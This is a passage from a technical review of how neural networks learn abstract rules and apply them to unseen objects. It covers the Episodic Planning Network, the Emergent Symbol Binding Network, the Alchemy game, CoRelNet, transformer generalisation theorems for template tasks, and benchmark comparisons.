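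The test neighbourhoods were new to the agent, but probably looked similar to many it had trained on. Although Ritter and colleagues describe them as part of a held-out city, their appendix lists the test region as the south-east of Paris and includes the other three quarters of Paris among the 12 training regions. The actions, the rewards and the kind of task were also the same as in training.

Larger maps are a better test of whether the agent had learned a general procedure. After training on maps with five intersections, the EPN performed only slightly worse on maps with seven and nine. A procedure for chaining moves is abstract in the same sense as the ABA rule, because it works whatever the places look like. If one move leads from a to b and another from b to c, the two together lead from a to c.

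More rounds of attention also helped. In experiments that replaced the photographs with simple codes, agents with two rounds did better than agents with one, and agents with four did better still, especially on the larger maps. Ritter and colleagues then trained separate networks to read the distance to the goal from the planner's output. These networks could read longer distances when the planner used more rounds. This resembles value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that works outwards from the goal. The poorer performance with fewer rounds suggests that the agent depends on the repeated processing, although being able to read the distances from the output does not prove that the agent uses them.

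### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) uses its memory to link items to roles. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (Sinha, Webb and Cohen, 2020) illustrates this with the sentence "I am a human", in which "I" fills the role of subject. In "ga ti ga", the syllable "ga" fills two roles, first item and third item. Roles correspond to the variables in Marcus's account of rules.

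The store has two columns. One holds keys, which the network's controller produces, and the other holds values, which are the embeddings of the items. The controller is an LSTM. In the version that Webb and colleagues published, each time step t runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the item into an embedding z_t.
2. The controller takes in the result of the previous lookup and produces a new key k_t and a gate g_t, a number between 0 and 1.
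3. The network takes the dot product of z_t with every stored embedding. A softmax turns these scores into weights w_i. Separately, a sigmoid function σ turns each score into a confidence value c_i between 0 and 1.
4. The network uses the weights to average the stored keys and their confidence values, and multiplies the result by the gate.
5. It stores k_t and z_t side by side as a new pair.

The lookup in steps 3 and 4 is

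$$r_t = g_t\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} w_i\,(k_i \,\|\, c_i), \qquad c_i = \sigma(\gamma\, z_i\cdot z_t + \beta)$$

where ‖ attaches the confidence value to the end of the key, and γ and β are learned numbers. The controller receives r_t at the next time step. After the last item it gets one extra step to process the final lookup, and then it answers. The embedding z_t goes into the store and into the comparisons, but never into the controller.

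The table traces "ga ti ga" through this procedure. It uses the normalised embeddings from the earlier CoRelNet example, in which "ga" has a dot product of 1 with itself and −2 with "ti". The gate is 1, and γ and β have their starting values of 1 and 0.

| Step | Item | Controller receives | Key stored with the item | Dot products with stored items | Lookup returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ga | zeros | k₁ | none | zeros |
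| 2 | ti | zeros | k₂ | ga: −2 | k₁, confidence 0.12 |
| 3 | ga | k₁, confidence 0.12 | k₃ | ga: 1, ti: −2 | 0.95k₁ + 0.05k₂, confidence 0.70 |
| Extra | none | 0.95k₁ + 0.05k₂, confidence 0.70 | none | none | none |

The controller thus receives evidence that the second item matched the first poorly and the third matched it well. For "ga ti ti", the last lookup would instead return 0.05k₁ + 0.95k₂, again with confidence 0.70. "Wo fe wo" would produce the same numbers as "ga ti ga", so the controller could not distinguish the two sequences.

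The keys acquire their meaning through training. At the first two steps the controller receives only zeros, so a trained network writes the same two keys, k₁ and k₂, for every problem. This pattern appears in the keys of a trained ESBN. The two keys can therefore act as symbols for "first item" and "second item".

The confidence value is necessary because the softmax weights add up to 1. At step 2 the store has only one entry, which gets a weight of 1 however poor the match, so without the confidence value the lookup would return k₁ whether the two items were the same or different. When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence value, the ESBN could not learn the same–different task at all and learned RMTS much more slowly. It still learned identity rules and distribution-of-three as well as before, probably because those tasks require only finding the best match, not measuring how good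 it is.

### Storing events and binding roles

The ESBN and the EPN both store embeddings and look them up by similarity, but the EPN combines past events into a plan, while the ESBN replaces an item with the key for its role. The ESBN's controller, which makes the decision, therefore receives only keys and confidence values. The EPN's policy network receives the embeddings of the current observation and the goal directly, along with a vector that the planner computes from the contents of past observations.

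A memory alone therefore does not impose a relational bottleneck. The Neural Turing Machine (NTM), an LSTM that reads from and writes to an external memory, also lacks one because its controller receives every item's embedding. It could in principle learn to separate roles from items. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment in which it applied learned structure to new items after training on a dense sample of possible items. In their own tests, it did poorly when they withheld 95 of the 100 characters, while the ESBN stayed at 95% or above. They conclude that the NTM can bind roles to items but does not learn to do so from limited training.

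The ESBN's restriction has the same drawback as CoRelNet's, because its controller cannot base a decision on an item's own features, such as the colour of a tile. Webb and colleagues suggest that future versions might encourage this separation between the controller and item features during training instead of enforcing it.

### Alchemy

A stored event helps only if the agent learns to use it. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) introduced *Alchemy*, a video game that tests whether agents discover and use hidden structure. The player tries to raise the value of stones by dipping them into potions, then drops them into a cauldron to score points. An episode has ten trials, each with three stones and twelve potions in up to six colours. A hidden "chemistry", one of 167,424 possible, determines what the potions do. It stays the same throughout an episode and changes in the next.

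Some rules hold in every chemistry. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects. If red makes stones larger in one episode, green makes them smaller, and if red changes their colour in another, green changes it back. A player that knows this rule can learn what both potions do by trying one of them.

Wang and colleagues tested an LSTM agent and an agent with a transformer that attends to its past. Both could retain information from one trial to the next, though neither had a separate event store like the EPN's. The LSTM agent scored 140 and the transformer agent 156. A program that used potions at random until a stone reached the top value scored 146. An "ideal observer", which knew the general rules and worked out the chemistry from what it observed, scored 284. The transformer agent did no better on a symbolic version without the 3D graphics and movement, even after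 a billion training episodes.

The transformer agent's actions revealed enough to narrow down the chemistry, but unlike the ideal observer, it used no fewer potions in the last trial than in the first. Its choices fitted a model that ignored the pairs of potions with opposite effects better than one that used them. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent the chemistry as an extra input in the symbolic version, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's.

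Changing the training had nearly as large an effect. The researchers added training tasks, such as reporting how many stones and potions of each kind were present. On the symbolic version, the agent then came close to the ideal observer without any extra information during the test. Its transformer was evidently capable of using the structure but had not learned to do so from game rewards alone.

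Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) provide further evidence for this in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer on one million episodes of random play to predict the next observation and reward. A search program then used these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. The combination clearly outperformed the 2021 transformer agent on symbolic Alchemy after training on a thousandth as many episodes. The gain came from the search as well as the training objective.

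An EPN agent also did well, but only after a change to the game's interface. AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, combined an LSTM with a store of past transformations and a single block of self-attention. In the original symbolic game, the agent picks a potion by its slot, and the colour in a slot can change between trials. The researchers let the agent pick a colour instead and gave it the number of potions left in each colour. They then tested each trained agent with and without its memory:

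| What the agent received and chose | Score with memory | Score with memory left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Potion counts by colour; chose a colour | 272.9 | 168.9 |
| Original observations; chose a colour | 243.8 | 171.6 |
| Original observations; chose a slot | 156.3 | 156.7 |

With the original actions, the agent had a record of past transformations but gained nothing from it. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the slots, because the same action could have different effects in different trials of one episode. The agent would have had to work out which colour was in the slot before its memory could help. The researchers solved this binding problem by changing the interface while keeping the architecture the same.

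Even the best agent learned the general rules only partly. It made fewer useless moves than the random program, but it could have avoided many of those it did make by using the fact that potions come in opposite pairs or that a potion changes the same feature in different stones. Its score of 273 against the ideal observer's 284 therefore overstates how well it learned the rules. Without penalties for wasted moves during training, it scored 236, which the researchers take as a sign that exploration was part of the difficulty.

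*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) removes exploration from Alchemy, leaving only inference, by giving a transformer examples of transformations and asking it to predict another. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses a related game in which the agent chooses which stone and potion to combine at each of five steps. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) keeps both exploration and inference but presents Alchemy as text so that large pretrained models can play it.

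The EPN that Kumar and colleagues trained on the tile game follows AlKhamissi's design more closely than Ritter's. It applies one layer of self-attention to a fixed number of past observations and actions and feeds the result to an LSTM, so it lacks the repeated rounds of self-attention that improved planning in StreetLearn. Uncovered tiles also stay visible in the tile game, so its memory mostly repeats what the current board shows. This may help explain why the plain LSTM typically outperformed this EPN.

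## What can be proved about rules applied to unseen objects

If a network answers only from comparisons between items, a short proof shows when a learned rule carries over to new objects. Transformers and fully connected networks can also use information about the items themselves, so a proof about them has to account for how training affects their use of that information.

### The proof for similarity matrices

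In symbols, a network such as CoRelNet, with encoder φ and decision stage D, computes

$$R(X)_{ij} = \langle \phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\rangle, \qquad \text{answer} = D(R(X))$$

Suppose X is a familiar sequence, X′ is a sequence of new objects, and R(X) = R(X′). D is a fixed function after training, so D(R(X)) = D(R(X′)). If the network answers X correctly and the rule requires the same answer for X′, the network also answers X′ correctly. Applying a softmax to the matrix doesn't change this result, because equal matrices have equal softmaxes.

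The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained or how many objects it saw. It also doesn't show that D has learned the rule, since a wrong answer carries over to unseen objects as reliably as a right one.

Two sets of embeddings have the same matrix exactly when one set is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other. Suppose the encoder now gives "ga" the embedding (1, 0) and "ti" the embedding (0, 1), while the new syllables "wo" and "fe" get (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). All four have length 1, and the dot product is 0 within each pair, so "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" both give

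$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

### When new objects have similar embeddings

The proof holds only if the encoder separates "same" pairs from "different" pairs as widely for new objects as for old ones. If it instead gives "wo" the embedding (1, 0) and "fe" the embedding (0.96, 0.28), their dot product is 0.96, so every 0 in the matrix becomes 0.96.

The encoder can cause trouble even when the decision stage applies a sensible rule. For example, a decision stage that calls two items the same when their similarity exceeds 0.5 was always right about the old syllables "ga" and "ti", but it would call the new syllables "wo" and "fe" the same and mistake "wo fe wo" for AAA. Another decision stage might separate ABA from ABB by subtracting the similarity of items 2 and 3 from that of items 1 and 3. This gives 1 for ABA and −1 for ABB on the old syllables,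 but only 0.04 and −0.04 on the new ones. The signs are still right, but a small error in the similarities could reverse them.

Temporal context normalisation, which rescales each feature across the sequence, would fix this example. It brings any difference between "wo" and "fe" to a standard size, so both ABA triplets again give the same matrix. However, it does the same to accidental differences. If two pictures of one object produce slightly different embeddings, normalising that pair gives +1 and −1 on every feature where they differ, as it would for two different objects.

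*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to binary codes. The network compares two objects bit by bit. A new object has unfamiliar bits, but their agreement with another object's bits follows familiar patterns. This explains why accuracy fell only slightly when the network trained on very few objects. But on unseen shapes, its accuracy fell as much as that of transformer-based networks.

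### What the matrix leaves out

The same proof also shows a limitation of this design. In the first example, "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" have the same matrix, so the network has to give both the same answer. If the rule is "answer yes if the first syllable is ga", one of those answers will be wrong. With this rule and equally common triplets, training cannot raise the network's accuracy on the two above 50%.

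Altabaa and colleagues call a task partially relational if relations help to solve it but are not enough on their own. They put mathematics problems and language understanding in this category.

A symmetric dot product also cannot express order, because it gives "5 is larger than 2" and "2 is larger than 5" the same score. Separate projections for the two items solve this. Let the first item's projection be (size, 1) and the second's be (1, −size). The dot product is then the first size minus the second:

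$$(5, 1)\cdot(1, -2) = 3, \qquad (2, 1)\cdot(1, -5) = -3$$

The sign gives the right answer for any two different sizes, including sizes that never came up in training.

Altabaa and colleagues arranged 64 random vectors in an arbitrary order and trained networks on up to half of the 4,096 possible pairs. The networks then had to order pairs they had not seen, which required reasoning such as "a comes before b and b before c, so a comes before c". The Abstractor and a CoRelNet with separate projections learned the task. PrediNet had limited success, while the standard CoRelNet and an MLP failed completely. The test used new pairs of familiar objects. Because the order was arbitrary, no learner could have placed a new object in it.

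In principle, a symmetric network could get around the limit by using the diagonal of its matrix, which holds the squared length of each embedding. The encoder could give larger items longer embeddings, and the decision stage could then compare their squared lengths. The standard CoRelNet did not learn such a solution here.

### Which relations dot products can express

Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Approximation of relation functions and attention mechanisms*, work out exactly which relations each kind of dot product can approximate. A symmetric one is limited to positive-definite relations. These are symmetric relations for which the following sum is never negative, whatever items x_i and weights c_i one chooses:

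$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, r(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$$

Every symmetric dot product meets this condition, because the sum then equals the squared length of the vector Σ c_i φ(x_i). Altabaa and Lafferty show the converse, which is harder to prove: a large enough MLP encoder can approximate any continuous relation that meets the condition as closely as desired.

The condition also excludes some symmetric relations, such as one that is 1 for different items and 0 for identical ones. For two different items with weights of 1 and −1, the sum is −2, so no symmetric dot product can express "different" in this form. It can express "same", but the decision stage then has to reverse the score to detect "different".

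With two separate encoders, dot products can approximate any continuous relation. For a finite set of items, the scores form a table that can always be factored into two vectors per item, one as query and one as key, whose dot products give the scores. For continuous inputs, Altabaa and Lafferty divide the input space into small cells and treat each cell as an item.

This can take an enormous network. The number of neurons grows in proportion to δ^(−2d), where δ is the width of the cells and d is the number of input dimensions. With δ = 0.1, that is 10⁴ neurons for two dimensions and 10²⁰ for ten, ignoring constant factors. The growth is much slower if the relation depends on only a few smooth features of the input, such as colour.

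Altabaa and Lafferty also apply the result to attention. If each query ranks the possible items by relevance, and the ranking is suitably continuous, some attention mechanism can retrieve approximately the most relevant item.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The construction for finite sets is in effect a lookup table, so it has no entry for a new item. The invariance proof depends on limits to what a similarity-matrix network can represent. A network that can represent every relation lacks those limits, so a proof that it applies rules to unseen objects would have to be about training.

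### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, provide such a proof for a family of problems they call template tasks. A template is a string that can contain ordinary symbols and wildcards, and each template has a label. To make an example, one replaces every wildcard with a different symbol that is not already in the template. The ABA–ABB task has two templates:

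$$\alpha\beta\alpha \to +1, \qquad \alpha\beta\beta \to -1$$

Templates can also describe short programs. For example, a program might set α to 1 and β to −1 and then print α, where α and β are wildcards that stand for variable names. A network generalises to unseen symbols if its output is close to the right label for every string that matches a template, including strings made entirely of symbols that did not appear in training.

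The family covers several standard tests of abstract rules. Relational match-to-sample needs 40 templates and distribution-of-three needs 144, if each object is a single symbol rather than a picture.

### Why a fully connected network fails

In their first theorem, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that an MLP with a separate input unit for every symbol at every position, trained from random weights by the usual methods, will not generalise to unseen symbols however much data it gets. The theorem applies when the templates contain only wildcards and do not all have the same label.

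The weights of the units for "wo" and "fe" remain untrained, and the unit for "wo" in first position has no connection with the unit for "wo" in third position. "Wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" therefore each activate three unrelated sets of random weights. Averaged over random starting weights, the trained network's output must be the same for both strings.

If this average output is a, the mean squared error is at least (a − 1)² on the string labelled +1 and (a + 1)² on the string labelled −1. One of these is always at least 1, which is the error of a network that always answers 0. This makes Marcus's argument about untrained input units precise. Some weights would let an MLP solve the task, but training doesn't find them.

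The result depends on how symbols enter the network. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, represented each symbol by a random vector that was the same in both positions. An MLP can then judge whether two new symbols match. In one solution with four hidden units, s(z) is the sum of the numbers in vector z, and the network computes

$$|s(z)+s(z')| - 10\,|s(z)-s(z')|$$

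The second term is zero for identical symbols, and the result is positive. The result is negative about 94% of the time for two different random symbols, and a factor larger than 10 would bring that rate closer to 100%.

Whether training finds a solution like this depends on how much it changes the hidden layer. When training changes the layer substantially, Tong and Pehlevan's theory predicts about 97% accuracy after training on only five symbols, and their simulations agreed closely. When the layer barely changes, the number of training symbols needed can grow with the square of the vectors' length. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that plain MLPs learn ABA and ABB from varied data. This does not contradict the theorem either, because their test symbols came from the training vocabulary and the embeddings were shared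 across positions.

### When a transformer succeeds

A transformer uses one embedding for "wo" wherever it occurs, so "wo fe wo" contains a detectable match between positions 1 and 3. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that this can be enough. With n training examples, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn) that the network's output differs from the right label by no more than

$$C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

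The constants c and C depend on the task and the network's settings. The theorem covers any finite set of templates as long as no string matches two of them.

ρ measures how diverse the symbols are. It is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol replaces a wildcard in an example. If the two wildcards of ABA are drawn evenly from 100 symbols, each symbol appears in 2% of the examples, so ρ is 50.

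Halving the bound takes four times as many examples and four times as much diversity. Adding examples alone is not enough, because the second term does not shrink when the set of symbols is fixed. The theorem does not determine how many examples a particular task needs, since it gives no value for C.

In the proof, the trained network's answer to a new string depends on how similar the whole string is to each training example, as measured by the network's internal features. "Wo fe wo" shares no symbols with "ga ti ga", but both have the same pattern of matches between positions. The new string is therefore about as similar to the other training examples as "ga ti ga" is, and the network gives it approximately the average label of the ABA examples. For the MLP, similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. A string of new symbols has no symbols in common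 with any training example, so the MLP can't distinguish ABA from ABB in such strings.

In practice, transformers needed a surprisingly large number of examples even for two-template tasks. The proof suggested a remedy. An attention head scores a pair of embeddings x_i and x_j through a learned matrix, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues added one trainable number a to each head:

$$x_i^\top\left(W_KW_Q^\top + aI\right)x_j = x_i^\top W_KW_Q^\top x_j + a\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

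The extra term is a plain dot product, the same comparison that CoRelNet uses. It cut the data needed on several template tasks by about a factor of ten.

### Copying an unseen symbol

Choosing between fixed labels is easier than producing a new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues study the simplest case of producing a symbol, in which the network must return the one symbol it receives. They prove that, as the embeddings become very long, early training reduces the error on familiar symbols but not on unseen ones.

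A small example shows why. Let two training symbols have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let an unseen symbol have (0, 0, 1). From the training symbols, a head could learn a matrix that copies the first two numbers and ignores the third:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model copies both training symbols perfectly but outputs (0, 0, 0) for the unseen one. Long random embeddings are almost at right angles to one another, so learning to copy some of them does little to help the model copy the rest.

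The remedy is again one trainable number per head, b. The matrix that produces the head's output changes from W_V W_Oᵀ to W_V W_Oᵀ + bI. The added term passes on the embedding the head attends to, multiplied by b. When training on familiar symbols increases b, the head also gets better at copying unfamiliar ones.

The two changes together added 288 parameters to the 117 million in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained the model from scratch on Wikipedia text, the changes lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. The gain is modest, and predicting Wikipedia text does not test rule learning alone.

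### Where real training departs from the theorems

The transformer theorem describes a one-layer network of infinite width with a cosine activation function. Training changes only its last layer, and the other weights keep their random starting values. Some of these simplifications may matter little. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained only the last layer of a finite transformer, it generalised, but it needed more data than when they trained every layer.

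Symbol diversity is more of a problem, because symbols in real data rarely appear equally often. If one word fills a role in a tenth of the examples, ρ cannot exceed 10, however many other words appear. The theorem then allows a large error but does not prove that one will occur.

The copying theorem covers only the start of training, and later training can undo its remedy. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that the embeddings of unused symbols drift together as training continues. This breaks the assumption that "same" and "different" stay apart. The network they studied uses the same vectors to read symbols and to produce them. As training makes it less likely to output any unused symbol, it pushes all of their vectors in much the same direction. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights a little at every step, also wears away the differences between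 them. For ordinary gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the distance between two unused vectors by at most

$$1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p$$

Here λ is the weight decay strength, η is the step size, r is an upper bound on the length of the network's final features, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either symbol. Once r²p falls below λ, the vectors move closer together at every step. In experiments with AdamW, a more common training method, unused vectors became much more alike than used ones even without weight decay.

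Lazić and colleagues then trained transformers to solve logic problems with up to 9,600 different symbols and tested them on symbols not used in training. A version of the copying remedy worked with one unseen symbol if the training symbols were diverse enough, but it failed when all the symbols in a problem were unseen, however diverse the training symbols were. Keeping the embeddings at their random starting values allowed the networks to generalise. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked if the training symbols were diverse enough or the copying remedy was used. Neither fixing nor resetting the embeddings is a good general solution, because language models benefit from embeddings that encode what words mean.

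The same drift appears in Gemma 3, a family of Google language models whose vocabulary includes 99 deliberately unused symbols. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) was 0.78 between unused symbols and 0.09 between ordinary ones. In the largest model, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01. Larger models therefore seem to come closer to meeting the assumption, at least for these symbols.

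By contrast, when a network receives pictures, its encoder computes a new object's embedding from the pixels, using weights that training has already adjusted. No theorem here guarantees that two new pictures will get clearly different embeddings, so this has to be tested.

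## Rule tests with objects withheld from training

Webb and colleagues ran this kind of test with their 100 characters, shown as small greyscale pictures. They compared the ESBN with seven other networks on same–different, RMTS, distribution-of-three and identity rules.

The seven comparison networks were the LSTM, the Neural Turing Machine (NTM), the transformer, the RN, PrediNet, Metalearned Neural Memory (MNM) and the Temporal Relation Network (TRN). MNM's memory is itself a small neural network, and the TRN is a version of the RN that also processes items in threes. Every network used the same encoder design, which turned each picture into 128 numbers and was trained along with the rest of the network.

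### The ESBN and its rivals

Withholding characters also limits how many different problems the researchers can make. With only characters A and B left, for example, the same–different task has four problems: AA, BB, AB and BA. The table gives the number of training problems in each condition.

| Task | 0 withheld | 50 withheld | 85 withheld | 95 withheld | 98 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
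| Same–different | 18,810 | 4,900 | 420 | 40 | 4 |
| RMTS | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 480 | – |
| Distribution-of-three | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 360 | – |
| Identity rules | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,640 | – |

Webb and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind in each condition, with a new set of problems for each network. The next table shows average test accuracy in per cent. Each cell gives the accuracy with 85 characters withheld, then the accuracy in the hardest condition (98 withheld for same–different, 95 for the other tasks).

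| Network | Same–different (chance 50) | RMTS (chance 50) | Distribution-of-three (chance 25) | Identity rules (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 95.0 | 99.5 → 99.7 | 99.9 → 99.2 |
| Transformer | 100.0 → 72.3 | 99.1 → 79.8 | 92.7 → 32.1 | 92.0 → 67.1 |
| NTM | 94.9 → 53.3 | 96.8 → 80.1 | 94.3 → 34.0 | 93.9 → 64.9 |
| MNM | 97.8 → 52.3 | 98.7 → 50.0 | 90.6 → 32.2 | 90.8 → 61.5 |
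| LSTM | 96.9 → 54.8 | 94.9 → 60.7 | 92.9 → 34.8 | 92.1 → 62.5 |
| PrediNet | 96.0 → 61.6 | 94.6 → 68.4 | 93.3 → 27.8 | 89.8 → 59.9 |
| RN | 100.0 → 66.8 | 99.5 → 79.6 | 72.2 → 26.5 | 48.7 → 41.4 |

The ESBN scored at least 95% in every condition, and its rivals all scored far lower in the hardest ones. But after training on only 15 characters, all the rivals in the table except the RN, including a plain LSTM, applied all four rules to 85 new characters with about 90% accuracy or higher. On same–different, the transformer and the RN were almost perfect after training on 40 problems and failed only when trained on four.

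The large gap therefore appears only when training material is extremely scarce. On most of the tasks, the last step cuts both the number of characters and the number of problems, so it is hard to tell which shortage lowers accuracy. The identity rules task comes closest to separating the two. The networks still had 8,640 training problems, some of them duplicates, yet the transformer's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 67.1%, so having few distinct characters is probably harmful in itself.

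The RN scored only 35.6% on distribution-of-three even when the test used familiar characters, so poor transfer alone can't explain its failures. Webb and colleagues suggest that the RN is biased towards relations between two items, while distribution-of-three and identity rules depend on relations among three.

The ESBN also learned faster. With no characters withheld, it reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 100 to 200 weight updates, each based on 32 problems. On the three harder tasks, the other models needed thousands or tens of thousands of updates.

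### What normalisation contributes

All the scores in that table come from networks with temporal context normalisation, which rescales each feature across the items in a problem. This step does part of the comparison. If the two pictures in a same–different problem are identical, every feature equals its own mean, and subtracting the mean leaves zero. The normalisation then adds a learned offset that is the same for every problem, so the next stage receives the same input for all identical pairs, whichever character they show. If the characters differ, some features are not zero after the mean is subtracted.

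A network that answers identical pairs correctly in training must then answer new identical pairs correctly, so its errors can only be on different pairs. Half the test problems were identical pairs. If the transformer got all of those right, its 72.3% accuracy after four training problems means it recognised about 45% of the different pairs. The LSTM's 54.8% would mean it recognised only about 10% of them and answered "same" to nearly every problem.

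On RMTS, Webb and colleagues normalised each pair of pictures separately because this worked better. This gave every network a second advantage, because it grouped the six pictures into the three pairs to be compared.

The next table shows how much the two strongest networks depended on normalisation when 95 characters were withheld.

| Task | ESBN with | ESBN without | Transformer with | Transformer without |
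|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same–different | 100.0 | 49.8 | 100.0 | 73.7 |
| RMTS | 95.0 | 51.0 | 79.8 | 49.9 |
| Distribution-of-three | 99.7 | 62.0 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Identity rules | 99.2 | 95.2 | 67.1 | 38.6 |

Without normalisation, the ESBN never learned same–different, even with familiar characters, and it performed at chance on this version of RMTS. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or other learning rates might have helped. The ESBN kept its lead on the other two tasks, so the memory design seems to explain more of its advantage there.

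PrediNet was the clear exception to the benefit. On same–different with 95 characters withheld, it scored 67.2% with normalisation and 90.0% without.

### More data and other encoders

The RN became much more accurate when Webb and colleagues gave it 100,000 training problems instead of 10,000. With 50 characters withheld, its accuracy rose from 50.6% to 84.6% on distribution-of-three and from 40.2% to 99.7% on identity rules. With none withheld, it rose to 84.5% and 89.2%, respectively, although individual runs varied a lot. They could not run this test with 95 characters withheld, because the remaining five characters do not make enough different problems.

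Building in comparisons of three items helped less. On the original 10,000 problems with 50 characters withheld, the TRN scored 77.5% on distribution-of-three but 43.6% on identity rules. Webb and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, the RN compares every pair in both orders, which gives it extra training in applying one comparison consistently. The TRN loses much of this benefit because it takes items only in their original order. Second, both tasks require comparing one row of three with another, not just inspecting a single row.

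The choice of encoder greatly affected the transformer but barely affected the ESBN. Webb and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random projection, a single layer whose weights keep their random starting values. The ESBN then scored 100% on distribution-of-three and identity rules in every condition, slightly better than before, and 93.8% on the hardest version of RMTS. The transformer dropped from 98.3% to 47.8% on identity rules even when no characters were withheld.

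A random projection usually gives different pictures different embeddings, which is nearly all the ESBN needs. The transformer apparently needed embeddings trained for the task. Its results with a trained encoder therefore reflect how well the encoder and the attention layer learned together, rather than attention alone.

The ESBN that failed at same–different without its confidence values reached 100% in every condition after the researchers put one learned entry into its memory before the first picture arrived. A new item could then retrieve a blend that included this default entry. The network evidently needs some sign of a poor match, though not necessarily a confidence value.

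### CoRelNet on the Relational Games

Kerg and colleagues tested CoRelNet on the four ESBN tasks, and it applied the rules it learned to new objects better than the ESBN did. These tasks therefore didn't require the ESBN's learned keys and recurrent controller, at least with a fixed number of items.

Kerg and colleagues then used the Relational Games, which Shanahan and colleagues had designed to test PrediNet. Each game places coloured shapes on a 3 × 3 grid, and the model must decide whether they satisfy a rule. Models train on pentominoes, shapes made of five squares, and are tested on hexominoes, made of six, and on striped patterns. Shanahan and colleagues presented the grid as one image, but Kerg and colleagues fed it in cell by cell.

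They also included CoRelNet-T, which replaces CoRelNet's MLP with a transformer layer that receives the rows of the similarity matrix. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with hexominoes first and stripes second. Chance is 25% for colour/shape, which has four possible answers, and 50% for the rest.

| Game | CoRelNet | CoRelNet-T | ESBN | PrediNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
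| Same: the two objects match | 94.7 / 90.4 | 98.7 / 98.4 | 60.9 / 60.5 | 99.1 / 97.7 | 96.3 / 93.6 |
| Between: in a line of three, the outer two match | 96.6 / 93.1 | 91.9 / 87.0 | 79.5 / 82.5 | 94.4 / 92.4 | 90.9 / 87.5 |
| Occurs: the top object also appears in the bottom row | 96.2 / 88.7 | 91.6 / 79.3 | 74.3 / 73.3 | 92.9 / 87.4 | 95.9 / 88.7 |
| Xoccurs: as above, and the other two bottom objects differ | 92.2 / 83.6 | 91.7 / 85.4 | 63.0 / 64.7 | 67.2 / 61.3 | 75.1 / 69.4 |
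| Row matching: both rows have the same pattern, such as AAB | 97.7 / 94.8 | 95.4 / 90.5 | 81.1 / 76.8 | 50.3 / 50.5 | 50.3 / 50.4 |
| Colour/shape: whether colour matches and whether shape matches | 47.2 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 74.9 | 89.1 |
| Left-of: the darker object is on the left | 99.2 | 97.6 | 49.9 | 94.9 | 96.0 |

CoRelNet had a large advantage in two games, *xoccurs* and *row matching*, which both require combining several comparisons. In *same*, *between* and *occurs*, the transformer and PrediNet either beat it or trailed it by at most about six points. The NTM, which has no relational bottleneck, scored 96.3% on *between* and 93.5% on *occurs* with hexominoes, and beat CoRelNet on *same* with 97.2%.

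Comparing the transformer with CoRelNet-T gives the clearest evidence of the bottleneck's effect, because both make their decisions with a transformer layer. When that layer received only similarities, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 95.4% on row matching with hexominoes, where the answer depends on overall sameness. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 49.6% on colour/shape, which depends on particular features, probably because a single similarity score for each pair of objects cannot convey clearly enough whether the colour, the shape or both match.

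Some of the scores at chance may reflect slow learning. Training on the games lasted 2,500 updates, but in the earlier study the models compared with the ESBN needed up to tens of thousands to learn the harder tasks. The transformer might have learned to match rows with longer training, so this result is better evidence that it learns slowly than that it cannot learn the rule.

The ESBN won the first comparison but came last in most of these games. Relational designs evidently differ from one another as much as from ordinary networks. The left-of game suggests one possible reason. Brightness belongs to a single object, but it can affect the length of that object's embedding, which appears on the diagonal of CoRelNet's matrix. The ESBN never compares an item with itself, and it scored at chance in this game.

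### Removing parts of the design

Kerg and colleagues changed their networks in several ways to see what the results depended on. First, they gave the decision stages of CoRelNet, CoRelNet-T and the ESBN the items' embeddings as well as the similarities. Average accuracy on new objects fell, although the networks could have ignored the extra input. Accuracy fell least on the distribution-of-three task.

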